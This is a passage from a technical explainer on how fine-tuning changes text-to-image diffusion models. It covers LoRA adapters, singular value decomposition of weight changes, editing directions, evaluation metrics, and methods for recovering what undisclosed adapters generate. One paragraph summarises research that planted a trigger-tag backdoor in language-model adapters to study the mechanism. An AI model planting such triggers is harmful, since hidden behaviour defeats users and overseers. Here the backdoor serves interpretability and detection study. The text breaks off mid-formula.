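# Finding and editing what a fine-tuned text-to-image model has learned, using directions in its weights and activations

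## What fine-tuning adds to a text-to-image model

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate pictures from written descriptions. A company or research group trains such a model once, on a very large collection of captioned images, and many other people then customise it. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a handful of images of one dog, one face or one drawing style. The model can then put that dog or face into scenes that nobody photographed. Fine-tuning produces a set of altered numbers, but nobody can tell by reading a hundred thousand decimals whether the model learned only the face or also the wallpaper behind it.

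Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in its activations (the intermediate values the network computes while producing an image). A direction is a vector along which the images change in one recognisable way, such as a beard growing in or a dog getting larger. By moving a fine-tuned model along the beard direction, a user can get a bearded version of the same person without new photographs or further fine-tuning. The base model is the pretrained model before customisation. Further training on chosen images turns it into a fine-tuned model, which is also called personalised when those images all show a single subject. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its larger successor SDXL, and most concern human faces.

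### From noise and a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In this design, an encoder compresses an image into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion model works only on latents, and a decoder turns them back into images. With a compression factor of 8 per side, an image 512 pixels square becomes a latent 64 cells square.

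Training takes the latent of a real image, mixes in a random amount of Gaussian noise, and adjusts the network until it predicts that noise well:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the latent, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the step that sets how much noise it contains, $c$ the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, so its layers come in several widths. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each of a fixed number of steps, the U-Net estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. With a deterministic sampling rule, the same starting noise, prompt and weights give the same image. Experiments on edited models therefore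 keep the starting noise and prompt fixed, so that any difference between two images comes from the weights.

The prompt enters through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 entries. Each cross-attention layer then holds three weight matrices, for queries, keys and values:

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y),\quad \text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

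The features $\varphi(z_t)$ come from the picture in progress, one vector per position, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. So every position in the picture has a query, and every token has a key and a value. The product of a query and a key measures how well the position and token match. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. For the prompt "a red backpack on grass", $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together determine which positions draw on "backpack" and which on "grass", while $W_V$ determines what a position receives from the word it draws on. (The sizes printed for $W_Q$ and $W_V$ in the original paper appear to be swapped, since $W_Q$ has to accept image features and $W_V$ text vectors.) Self-attention layers do the same computation but take the queries, keys and values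 all from image features, so positions in the picture receive information from one another instead of from the prompt.

### Binding a subject to a rare word

A base model cannot draw one particular dog from a prompt, however detailed. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method needs three to five photographs of the subject, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier word and "dog" is the class. The ordinary denoising training then continues on these pairs until the identifier reliably produces this dog.

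The choice of words affects the result. An English word such as "special" already has a meaning that training must undo. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" tends to be split into single letters, which also carry strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore pick rare tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary. The class noun links the new word to everything the base model has already learned about dogs, including how they look from behind. The researchers tested the noun's effect on five subjects with Imagen, a Google text-to-image model. They measured how closely the generated images matched real photographs in the features of DINO, an image network trained without labels. The score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. A backpack trained under the noun "can" sometimes came out cylindrical.

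Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by fine-tuning all layers, and this had a side effect. The model slowly lost the ability to draw other members of the class, so that a plain request for "a dog" drifted towards the dog in the training photographs. They call this language drift. More generally, drift is any change that fine-tuning makes to concepts it was not meant to touch. Their countermeasure is a second term in the training objective, the prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates about a thousand pictures for the prompt "a dog", and training then runs on both sets at once:

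$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c')\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is computed on the subject's photographs with the caption $c$ = "a [V] dog". The second is computed on pictures the model generated before fine-tuning, with the caption $c'$ = "a dog", and is weighted by $\lambda$. This version is for a network that predicts the noise, and it omits the factors that weight the time steps. Ruiz and colleagues write the same objective for a network that predicts the clean image. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for about 1,000 steps with $\lambda=1$ took five minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

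On 15 subjects with Imagen, adding the second term reduced the similarity between random members of the class and the training subject from 0.664 to 0.493, and made the pictures of the subject slightly more varied. Likeness to the subject fell a little, from 0.712 to 0.684 on the DINO score. The second term therefore reduced drift, but the comparison doesn't include the original base model, so it doesn't show how much drift remained. The term protects only what the class noun produces, and no part of it refers to other concepts such as cats, streets or painting styles. It also doesn't prevent some other failures. In the paper's examples, a backpack changes colour with the scenery in the prompt, and prompts close to the original setting produce near-copies of the training photographs.

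The training loss is of little help in spotting any of this. In *Is This Loss Informative?*, Voronov, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2023) followed the training of 48 subjects and styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The loss fluctuated too much to show even when learning had levelled off, mainly because each step draws new images, noise levels and noise. The levelling-off became visible once they evaluated the loss on one fixed batch of inputs. But even then the loss is a single number per step, so it cannot distinguish a learned face from a learned background. That requires looking at the weights or the images.

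The weights to examine depend on the fine-tuning method. The original DreamBooth changes the whole U-Net. Voronov and colleagues also tested two methods that change much less. Textual Inversion learns only a vector for the new word, and Custom Diffusion updates the key and value matrices of cross-attention.

### Low-rank adapters

For any of the U-Net's matrices, the weight change $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base one. After full fine-tuning it is as large as the matrix itself, so that a thousand personalised dogs would mean a thousand copies of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, solved this problem for language models, and users of image models adopted the solution. The base matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training only adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the weight change:

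$$W'=W+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the weight change can contain in that layer. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The $A$ and $B$ matrices from all adapted layers make up a LoRA adapter, a small file that people share separately from the base model. In the language model GPT-3, using rank 4 on the query and value matrices reduced the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An owner can add $BA$ directly to the base weights and subtract it later.

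The letter $\alpha$ has two meanings in this literature. Hu and colleagues use it for a constant that scales the adapter by $\alpha/r$, which mostly saves them from retuning the learning rate. In work on image models, it usually means the adapter's strength, which the user sets when generating images. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ applies the adapter as trained. Changing this strength moves the model's weights along a single direction, the adapter's whole weight change. The open question is how to find finer directions within that change.

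A rank-1 adapter shows best what a direction in weight space does. $B$ is then a single column $b$, $A$ a single row $a$, and for an input vector $x$

$$\Delta W\,x=b\,(a\cdot x).$$

The product $a\cdot x$ measures how far the input points along $a$, and the layer's output shifts along $b$ by that amount. In the value matrix of a cross-attention layer, the inputs are the vectors of the words in the prompt. Training tends to align $a$ with the identifier word's vector, but the output also shifts along $b$ for every other word whose vector overlaps with $a$. Drift therefore follows from how an adapter is computed, and its size depends on these overlaps.

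The best-studied collection of such adapters comes from Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024). In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, they used DreamBooth to train about 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each for one synthetic face. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) reused the collection in *Adapters as Data* and described its layout. The adapters change the query and value matrices in both self-attention and cross-attention, or four matrices per attention block. In a block of width $C$, three of these matrices map $C$ numbers to $C$ numbers, so each needs $C+C=2C$ parameters at rank 1. The cross-attention value matrix takes a text vector of length 768 as input, so it needs $C+768$. An adapter therefore has $7C+768$ parameters per block.

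| Block width $C$ | Parameters per block | Blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 3,008 | 5 | 15,040 |
| 640 | 5,248 | 5 | 26,240 |
| 1,280 | 9,728 | 6 | 58,368 |
| All | | 16 | 99,648 |

Rank 2 doubles the total to 199,296. Dravid and colleagues write that they fine-tuned only cross-attention layers, but they give the size as 100,000. At rank 1, cross-attention alone would come to $3C+768$ parameters per block, or 49,728 in all, so the description that includes self-attention must be correct.

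The 64 matrices that these adapters modify have about 46.8 million entries in total, while each adapter has 99,648 parameters, or 0.2 per cent of that number. Even 99,648 slightly overstates the freedom available, since doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves their product unchanged. The base model for this collection is Realistic Vision v5.1, a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for photorealistic portraits. The weight changes are measured from that model, so they don't include changes made by the portrait tuning.

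### Three measures

Editing a model should make the intended change to its pictures and leave the rest of each picture as it was. If the subject is a person, the pictures should still show the same person. Researchers usually check each of these requirements with one automatic measure.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on 400 million captioned images, that turn a picture and a sentence into vectors of the same length, and the score is based on the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as $2.5\cdot\max(\cos,0)$, because the cosines they saw in practice lay between roughly 0 and 0.4. Other authors report the cosine itself. Ruiz and colleagues give 0.305 for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion, which would be about 0.76 after rescaling, and Dravid and colleagues report values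 up to 4.13, which neither definition can produce. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. The score captures broad content well. Hessel and colleagues tested it on an existing set of captions in which one noun phrase had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, and the true caption scored higher in 87.2 per cent of cases. It is less reliable for fine facial attributes, where Dravid and colleagues call it noisy because a caption is too coarse a description.

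LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between two images, with 0 for identical ones. It comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Both images go through an image-recognition network, and the measure compares the features layer by layer:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\rVert_2^2$$

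The $\hat y$ are the normalised features at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. The weights $w_l$ were fitted to judgments in which people saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and picked the closer one. An individual judge would match the others' choices 73.9 per cent of the time on average. Plain pixel distance reached 63.2 per cent, and the network features reached 67 to 69 per cent even before the fit. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and colour shifts, so the fit reflects low-level similarity rather than, for example, whether a pair of glasses has appeared. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect LPIPS of 0, so the score is meaningful only alongside evidence that the edit took effect.

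The identity score measures whether two images show the same face. Dravid and colleagues use a detector to find the face in each image, then turn each face into a vector with the face-recognition network *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). The score is the similarity of the two vectors. FaceNet was trained on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of someone else, to place the matching pair closer to each other than to the third, despite changes in pose and lighting. In tests by Dravid and colleagues, ordinary DreamBooth adapters scored 0.69 when trained on several images of a person and 0.43 when trained on a single image. Some edits should lower the score because they change the face, such as an edit that makes a person heavier. The score doesn't work for subjects such as dogs or backpacks, so researchers compare those using general image features such as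 DINO's.

### Where to look for directions

There are three places to search, one of which is the weight change of a single adapter. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, splits this weight change into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by size. This requires only the adapter file. At rank 1, each matrix has only one pair, $a$ and $b$, so the method can separate directions within a matrix only in adapters of higher rank.

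Directions can also be found in a collection of adapters. The difference between two personalised models, one of a man with a beard and one of a man without, is not a beard direction, because the models also differ in many other ways. With thousands of adapters, half of them for bearded faces, those other differences can average out. The usual first step is principal component analysis, which writes each adapter as one long vector, subtracts the average, and finds the direction along which the adapters vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Dravid and colleagues kept the first thousand of these principal components for their "weights2weights" space, which describes each face with a thousand numbers instead of 99,648. All adapters must share the base model, the adapted layers and the rank, or the entries of their vectors do not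 correspond.

Principal components are ordered by how much variation they capture, not by what they mean, and even the first may capture little. Grävinghoff and colleagues ran the analysis on compressed codes that a neural network had computed from the same kind of adapters. The first component accounted for 3.1 per cent of the variation and the first 256 together for 40.9 per cent, so a few components cannot summarise the faces in that representation. Finding a direction for a named attribute also requires labels showing which adapters have it, and the resulting direction may pick up other attributes too. If most bearded faces in the collection are male, a direction fitted to "beard" will partly be a direction for "male". Two attributes are entangled when moving along the direction for one also changes the other.

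The last place to look for a direction is the running model, where one compares activations, or finished images, for prompts with and without an attribute. A direction in activation space has to be added again every time the model runs. One can also train a small new adapter until the images change in the intended way. This adapter, called a slider, is a direction in weight space that comes from the model's outputs. Both methods depend on the prompts and images chosen for them.

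Papers on all of these methods advertise edits "without retraining", and the phrase covers two different claims. Applying a direction never needs training. If $\theta$ stands for an adapter's weights and $n$ for the direction, the edited adapter is

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+s\,n,$$

where $s$ is the edit strength, the distance moved along the direction. This is one addition, and it takes a moment on any computer. Finding $n$ is another matter. A singular value decomposition is a short computation on an existing file. A slider needs its own training run, after which other people can reuse it. The directions of Dravid and colleagues rest on some 65,000 fine-tuning runs; now that these adapters are public, a further attribute only costs its labels and the solution of one system of linear equations, but a person who wanted the same for cartoon characters would first have to train a new collection.

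## Splitting one weight change into singular directions

Someone who downloads a single LoRA adapter often has no reliable description of the training images, but can still compute the singular value decomposition of the weight change $\Delta W$ in each layer:

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma V^{T}=\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{T}$$

The columns $v_j$ of $V$, called right singular vectors, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's input space. The columns $u_j$ of $U$, called left singular vectors, have the same properties in its output space. The singular values $\sigma_j$ are positive and in descending order, and there are at most as many as the adapter's rank. Each term $\sigma_ju_jv_j^{T}$ is itself a rank-1 adapter, called a "component" below.

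Given an input $z$, a component adds $\sigma_j(v_j^{T}z)\,u_j$ to the layer's output, just as a rank-1 adapter adds $b\,(a\cdot x)$. The right singular vectors therefore determine which inputs trigger the change, and the left ones determine what the layer then writes. Since the $u_j$ are at right angles, the squared contributions simply add up. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, give the size of the whole response as

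$$\lVert\Delta W z\rVert_2^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{T}z)^2$$

If an input is orthogonal to every $v_j$, the weight change adds nothing to the layer's output, so the layer computes exactly what the base model's layer would.

How much one can learn from a singular vector depends on the matrix it comes from. In the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the input $z$ is a word's vector from the text encoder, so one can rank words or whole prompts by their overlap with $v_1$. Qiu and colleagues use this overlap to search for an undisclosed training subject. Query matrices and self-attention layers take image features as input, and these exist only while the model is running, so the file contains nothing to compare $v_j$ with. Left singular vectors are harder to interpret in every layer, because a layer's output passes through the rest of the network before anyone can see its effect.

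The same method works on a fully fine-tuned model if we subtract each base matrix from its fine-tuned counterpart and decompose the difference. The base must be the model that fine-tuning started from, which for a face model may be Realistic Vision rather than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Full fine-tuning also changes convolution kernels, which are four-dimensional arrays. *SVDiff* (Han, Li et al., 2023) flattens each kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel before decomposing it.

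### Why the columns of $A$ and $B$ cannot be read directly

A LoRA file already contains what look like directions. Each row of $A$ is a vector in input space, and the matching column of $B$ is a vector in output space. But many different pairs of factors produce the same weight change. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, a paper on language models, point out that for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$

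$$BA=B(M^{-1}M)A=(BM^{-1})(MA).$$

Suppose $A$ has the rows $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $B$ has the columns $3u_1$ and $u_2$. With

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the rows become $v_1+v_2$ and $v_2$, and the columns become $3u_1$ and $u_2-3u_1$. Both files produce identical images for every prompt. Yet deleting the last row and column leaves $3u_1v_1^{T}$ in one file and $3u_1(v_1+v_2)^{T}$ in the other, so the two edited models behave differently. Which of these factorisations ends up in a file depends on accidents such as the random starting values of $A$.

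The singular value decomposition avoids the problem because it starts from the product $BA$, where $M$ has already cancelled. If the singular values are all different, the decomposition is unique except that the signs of $u_j$ and $v_j$ can be flipped together. If two are equal, rotating their right singular vectors within the plane they span, and the left ones to match, gives an equally valid decomposition. In practice, when two values are merely close, a few more training steps can turn their vectors a long way, so it helps to check the gaps between neighbouring singular values before naming any vector.

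At rank 1 the matrix $M$ is a non-zero number, so $a$ and $b$ are fixed apart from their scale and sign. The decomposition then only normalises them, and the singular value is $\sigma=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert$.

Masiak and colleagues remove the ambiguity by changing the adapter. Their TopKLoRA sets the negative entries of $Ax$ to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest of the rest before multiplying by $B$. Mixing the rows of $A$ would change which entries are kept, so the only changes that preserve the output are reordering the rows and multiplying them all by one positive number. But the adapter no longer amounts to one fixed $\Delta W$, so its owner cannot merge it into the base weights.

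### Deleting and rescaling components

Take a layer whose weight change has the singular values 3 and 1, and an input $z=0.6v_1+0.8v_2$. The layer adds

$$\Delta W z=3(0.6)\,u_1+1(0.8)\,u_2=1.8u_1+0.8u_2$$

to its output, with squared length $3.24+0.64=3.88$. The input points more towards $v_2$ than towards $v_1$, and yet $u_1$ accounts for 84 per cent of the squared response, because its singular value is three times as large.

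| Edit | Response to $z$ | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8u_1+0.8u_2$ | 3.88 |
| $\sigma_2$ set to 0 | $1.8u_1$ | 3.24 |
| $\sigma_2$ halved | $1.8u_1+0.4u_2$ | 3.40 |
| $\sigma_2$ doubled | $1.8u_1+1.6u_2$ | 5.80 |
| $\sigma_1$ set to 0 | $0.8u_2$ | 0.64 |
| Whole adapter at strength 0.5 | $0.9u_1+0.4u_2$ | 0.97 |

Lowering the adapter's overall strength shrinks the response without changing its direction. Editing a single component can also change the direction, and the effect depends on the input. Setting $\sigma_2$ to 0 leaves the response to an input along $v_1$ unchanged but removes the response to an input along $v_2$.

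The result can be saved as a normal adapter by splitting each singular value evenly between the factors, $B=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $A=\Sigma^{1/2}V^{T}$. *LoRAShield* (2025) does this after altering $\Delta W$ by gradient descent to stop an adapter from producing a chosen concept. This edit can raise the rank, so the method keeps only the $r$ largest components, which introduces a small error. Deleting or rescaling existing components never raises the rank, so the conversion is exact for those edits.

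People usually delete the smallest components because this changes $\Delta W$ the least. Eckart, Young and Mirsky proved that the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $\Delta W$ is the one that keeps its $k$ largest components, and that the squared error is the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values. In the example, deleting $\sigma_2$ gives a squared error of 1 out of a total of 10. *DuoLoRA* (2025) applies this reasoning to SDXL adapters of rank 64, and compares dropping small components with zeroing some of a layer's outputs. Zeroing outputs affects the largest components as much as the smallest, so it causes a larger error for the same number of parameters.

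But the theorem is about matrices, and it treats all input directions alike. Real prompts do not. A component with a small $\sigma_j$ can matter a great deal if most prompts contain a lot of $v_j$, and a large one is idle if none do. *Spectrum-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2024) derives a measure that takes the data into account:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\sigma_j}=(u_j\cdot\delta h)(v_j\cdot x)$$

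Here $\ell$ is a loss, $x$ the layer's input and $\delta h$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The formula is for the singular values of a base matrix, but it also holds for those of $\Delta W$, because the output depends on both matrices in the same linear way. A component gets a large gradient only if the input contains $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to movement along $u_j$. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) uses gradients to decide which singular values of a finished adapter to amplify and which to suppress, and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. As a control, it applies the same scaling factors to the same number of randomly chosen components. Without this control, an improvement attributed to choosing the right components could come from the change in the adapter's overall size.

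### What survives when components go

*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Custom Diffusion, provides the clearest test on an image model. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned the key and value matrices of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion with no limit on rank, subtracted the base matrices, and decomposed the difference. The singular values fell steeply. Keeping only the largest values, enough to make up 60 per cent of the sum of all singular values, reduced storage from 75 megabytes to about 15. The images scored about as well as before on likeness to the training photographs and on match to the prompt. When the values kept made up only 1 per cent of the sum, likeness to the photographs fell.

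The match to the prompt stayed high throughout because a heavily cut model approaches the base model, which follows prompts well and has never seen the subject. A text score alone would make the loss of the subject look harmless. Papers report percentages of both the plain sum and the sum of squares, which can differ. In the two-component example above, the larger component has 75 per cent of the plain sum but 90 per cent of the sum of squares. In a steeply falling series, the top 1 per cent of the plain sum probably means a single component per matrix, so the largest component alone was not enough for these subjects.

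Kumari and colleagues got better results by compressing the weight change after fine-tuning than by forcing the updates to be low-rank during training.

Style may need fewer components than the likeness of a particular object. In *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected SDXL adapters from the sharing site Civitai. The adapters' ranks varied widely, so they kept only the largest component of each matrix to give all adapters the same format. They then used these reduced adapters to fit a direction from anime to realistic style, which produced smooth edits both ways. Another direction, fitted to the attention value matrices of 857 rank-16 adapters, worked mainly towards realism. The largest components evidently retain a good deal of information about style. The comparison doesn't show how much they lose, because the two directions also came from different layers and sets of adapters,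 and the results were judged from example images.

Results differ on which layers have surplus components. *T-LoRA* (2025) examined adapters of rank 64 after 800 training steps and found that far fewer than 64 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the sum of singular values, especially in cross-attention. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) learned the rank of each matrix in SDXL during training. Among the query and value matrices for five subjects, many ended at rank 1, but those in cross-attention reached the maximum of 512 more often than those in self-attention. The two results may be compatible, since a matrix can have hundreds of components while a few of them account for most of its size. The *T-LoRA* measurement is also limited because it uses only the singular values of $B$, which change when $BM^{-1}$ replaces $B$. For any given adapter, decomposing $BA$ layer by layer is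 more informative than either general finding.

Some methods prune during training, so their results provide little evidence about deleting components from a finished file. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) removes the components with the lowest learned scores in stages and trains the rest further after each stage to make up for the loss. *AC-LoRA* (2025), a method for artistic styles, periodically decomposes the factors $A$ and $B$, zeroes the small singular values as noise, and adds random noise of the same variance before training continues. According to the paper, the part it keeps still contains some noise, so the size of a singular value does not cleanly separate signal from noise.

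### Using the base model's singular vectors

Han and colleagues' SVDiff also relies on a singular value decomposition, but of the base matrix $W$ instead of $\Delta W$. It keeps the base model's singular vectors and trains only a shift $\delta$ in its singular values:

$$W_\delta=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\max(\sigma+\delta,0))\,V^{T}$$

As long as no shifted singular value falls below zero, the weight change in an SVDiff model is $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the base weights' singular vectors and $\delta$ holds the shifts. Subtracting the base weights and decomposing the difference therefore gives the same singular vectors, reordered by the size of their shifts.

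On Stable Diffusion, a personalised subject takes up 1.7 megabytes in this form, compared with 3.66 gigabytes for a full set of weights. Han and colleagues report likeness and text match similar to DreamBooth's. They also limited how many singular values could shift. One per matrix was enough to reproduce the subject under its training prompt, but details suffered when the prompt described something new. The loss was smaller for a teddy bear than for a building or a panda sculpture, perhaps because the base model had already learned teddy bears well. Multiplying a finished shift by a factor strengthened or weakened the subject's features. At a factor of 2, the images departed from the prompt and turned dark.

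Different models can be compared when they share a fixed set of vectors, and Han and colleagues found that similar subjects, such as two plush toys, had similar shifts. Ordinary adapters cannot be compared this way, because the second component of one has no particular relation to the second component of another. Sharing vectors is a drawback when a user adds two subjects together, because both alter the same components. In some examples, adding full weight changes preserved the individual subjects better.

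The base model's singular directions cannot replace the adapter's own. *Prompt2Effect* (2026) projected the weight changes of adapters for 70 video effects onto the leading singular vectors of the base matrices and found that the changes were spread much more broadly over these vectors than the base weights were. These adapters were for image-to-video models, so the proportions may differ for still images. SVDiff also has limited capacity. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026) counts about 0.2 million trainable values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and notes that the method has no natural way to add more. In that paper's comparison, SVDiff preserved the base model's abilities well but was competitive only among very small adapters.

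### Why a component need not match a concept

Singular vectors are at right angles because the decomposition requires it, and nothing forces the things a model learns to be at right angles too. Suppose that fine-tuning taught one layer two associations of equal strength. The identifier word, with vector $a_1$, triggers a dog's markings $b_1$, and the word "sofa", with vector $a_2$, triggers the pattern $b_2$ of the owner's sofa:

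$$\Delta W=b_1a_1^{T}+b_2a_2^{T}$$

All four are unit vectors, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are at right angles, and the two word vectors overlap, with $a_1\cdot a_2=0.6$. The right singular vectors point along $a_1+a_2$ and $a_1-a_2$, with singular values of $\sqrt{1.6}\approx1.26$ and $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$, and the left singular vectors point along $b_1+b_2$ and $b_1-b_2$. Each component therefore mixes the dog and the sofa. Before any edit, the identifier produces $b_1+0.6b_2$, which is mostly dog. If someone deleted the smaller component to remove the sofa, the identifier would produce $0.8b_1+0.8b_2$, an equal mixture in which the sofa's coefficient has risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

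The size of a direction's singular value is an equally uncertain guide to its meaning. Qiu and colleagues assume that the intended subject is represented most strongly in the leading directions, because every training image reinforces it while incidental content varies. This is plausible for a dog photographed in ten places, but if every photograph shows the same sofa, the leading directions may represent the sofa too.

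The decomposition also treats each layer separately, so it does not link a component in one layer to the components in other layers that work with it. An adapter of rank 16 on the 64 attention matrices described earlier has 1,024 components. If a beard depends on small changes in twenty layers, no single component represents it. In their experiments on rank, Kumari and colleagues and Han and colleagues measured how well the whole subject survived, but neither group checked whether removing one component removed one recognisable attribute.

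The closest evidence on whether these directions have clear meanings comes from language models. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. On three benchmarks, the adapter achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The directions are unambiguous at rank 1, which makes this a favourable case for interpretation. Ward and colleagues recorded how strongly each of the 448 directions responded to each token, and another language model judged that 22 per cent of the directions responded to one clear thing.

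They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 responses together. This network rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and 62 per cent of its features passed the same test. Concepts seemed to be spread over several directions and layers, which would be expected if each layer has only one direction for everything it must learn. Attempts to steer the model along single directions were inconclusive, and had no noticeable effect until the response was more than 50 times its normal size.

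Masiak and colleagues deleted parts of higher-rank language-model adapters. They fine-tuned models to follow instructions and also to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a trigger tag appeared. They then searched for a set of adapter entries that could produce the triggered response on its own and whose removal stopped it. In a nine-layer adapter for the model gemma-2-2b, the median set made up 69.4 per cent of an ordinary LoRA adapter and 7.4 per cent of a TopKLoRA adapter. For ordinary LoRA, deleting a random set of the same size usually stopped the response too, so the search had not located anything specific. But the deleted entries were the raw rows of $A$ and columns of $B$, which any $M$ can mix. The response may therefore have seemed spread across many entries partly because the factorisation is arbitrary, and the experiment does not show how small the set would be if it were made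 of singular components.

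## Finding out what an undisclosed adapter was trained to generate

Websites that host adapters rely mostly on the uploader's description of what an adapter does. A moderator who distrusts that description has the adapter file and its base model, but not the training images or the trigger word (the identifier that makes the model generate the subject). Trying a few prompts is not enough, because a model with an adapter trained on one person's face may generate ordinary pictures until a prompt is close to the trigger word.

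*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) gives the most detailed count of adapters made to reproduce real people. It uses records up to 19 January 2025 from CivitAI, the most active site for sharing image models. Of the site's 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15.27 per cent) carried its "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real individuals. The count includes only flagged adapters, so it doesn't estimate how many went undisclosed. CivitAI later banned models of real people, and investigations suggest that about 5,000 of them moved to Hugging Face, a general model-hosting site.

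The information stored with an adapter often doesn't show what it was trained to generate. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that about 21 per cent of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform contained a detailed training record, with data on captions and trigger words. Another 45 per cent listed only the base model, a step count and one trigger word. Uploaders control all of these fields and can leave them incomplete or make them misleading.

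### Searching the weights for a revealing prompt

For the moderator's task, Qiu and colleagues built SCOPE, which returns a prompt that makes the adapted model generate the adapter's main subject, along with the resulting pictures. It looks for a prompt that aligns with the strongest input directions of the weight change and whose pictures are consistent with one another and different from the base model's. Because checking the pictures requires running the diffusion model several times per candidate, SCOPE first narrows the candidates using the weights alone and renders only a short list.

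The first stage uses the layers whose input depends only on the prompt, namely the adapted layers of the text encoder and the key and value matrices of cross-attention. SCOPE sorts them into three groups: the text encoder, the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image, and the half that enlarges it again. In each layer it decomposes the weight change and keeps the two leading right singular vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $\hat h$ is a token's vector scaled to length one, the token's alignment score in that layer is

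$$g=(v_1\cdot\hat h)^2\,(v_2\cdot\hat h)^2.$$

Multiplying the two terms favours tokens that overlap with both directions. SCOPE uses the singular values to choose which directions to keep, but not to compute the score, so a token with a higher score can produce a smaller response from the layer. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, a token with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.130 and has a squared response of 3.60. A token with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.1 scores only 0.006 but has a squared response of 5.77.

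The text encoder often splits names into pieces that score poorly on their own, so SCOPE assembles pieces and scores them as whole words. It joins each group's 30 best opening pieces to every possible final piece, then tries inserting a middle piece into the most promising results. It ranks the assembled words together with the encoder's ordinary vocabulary, and separately ranks 3,000 common phrases from a public collection of prompts. For each group, it keeps the 30 best words and 20 best phrases.

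A full prompt contains three entries from each group's pool. The encoder computes each word's vector in the context of the others, so words that score well alone may score badly together. SCOPE therefore scores the complete prompt $p$:

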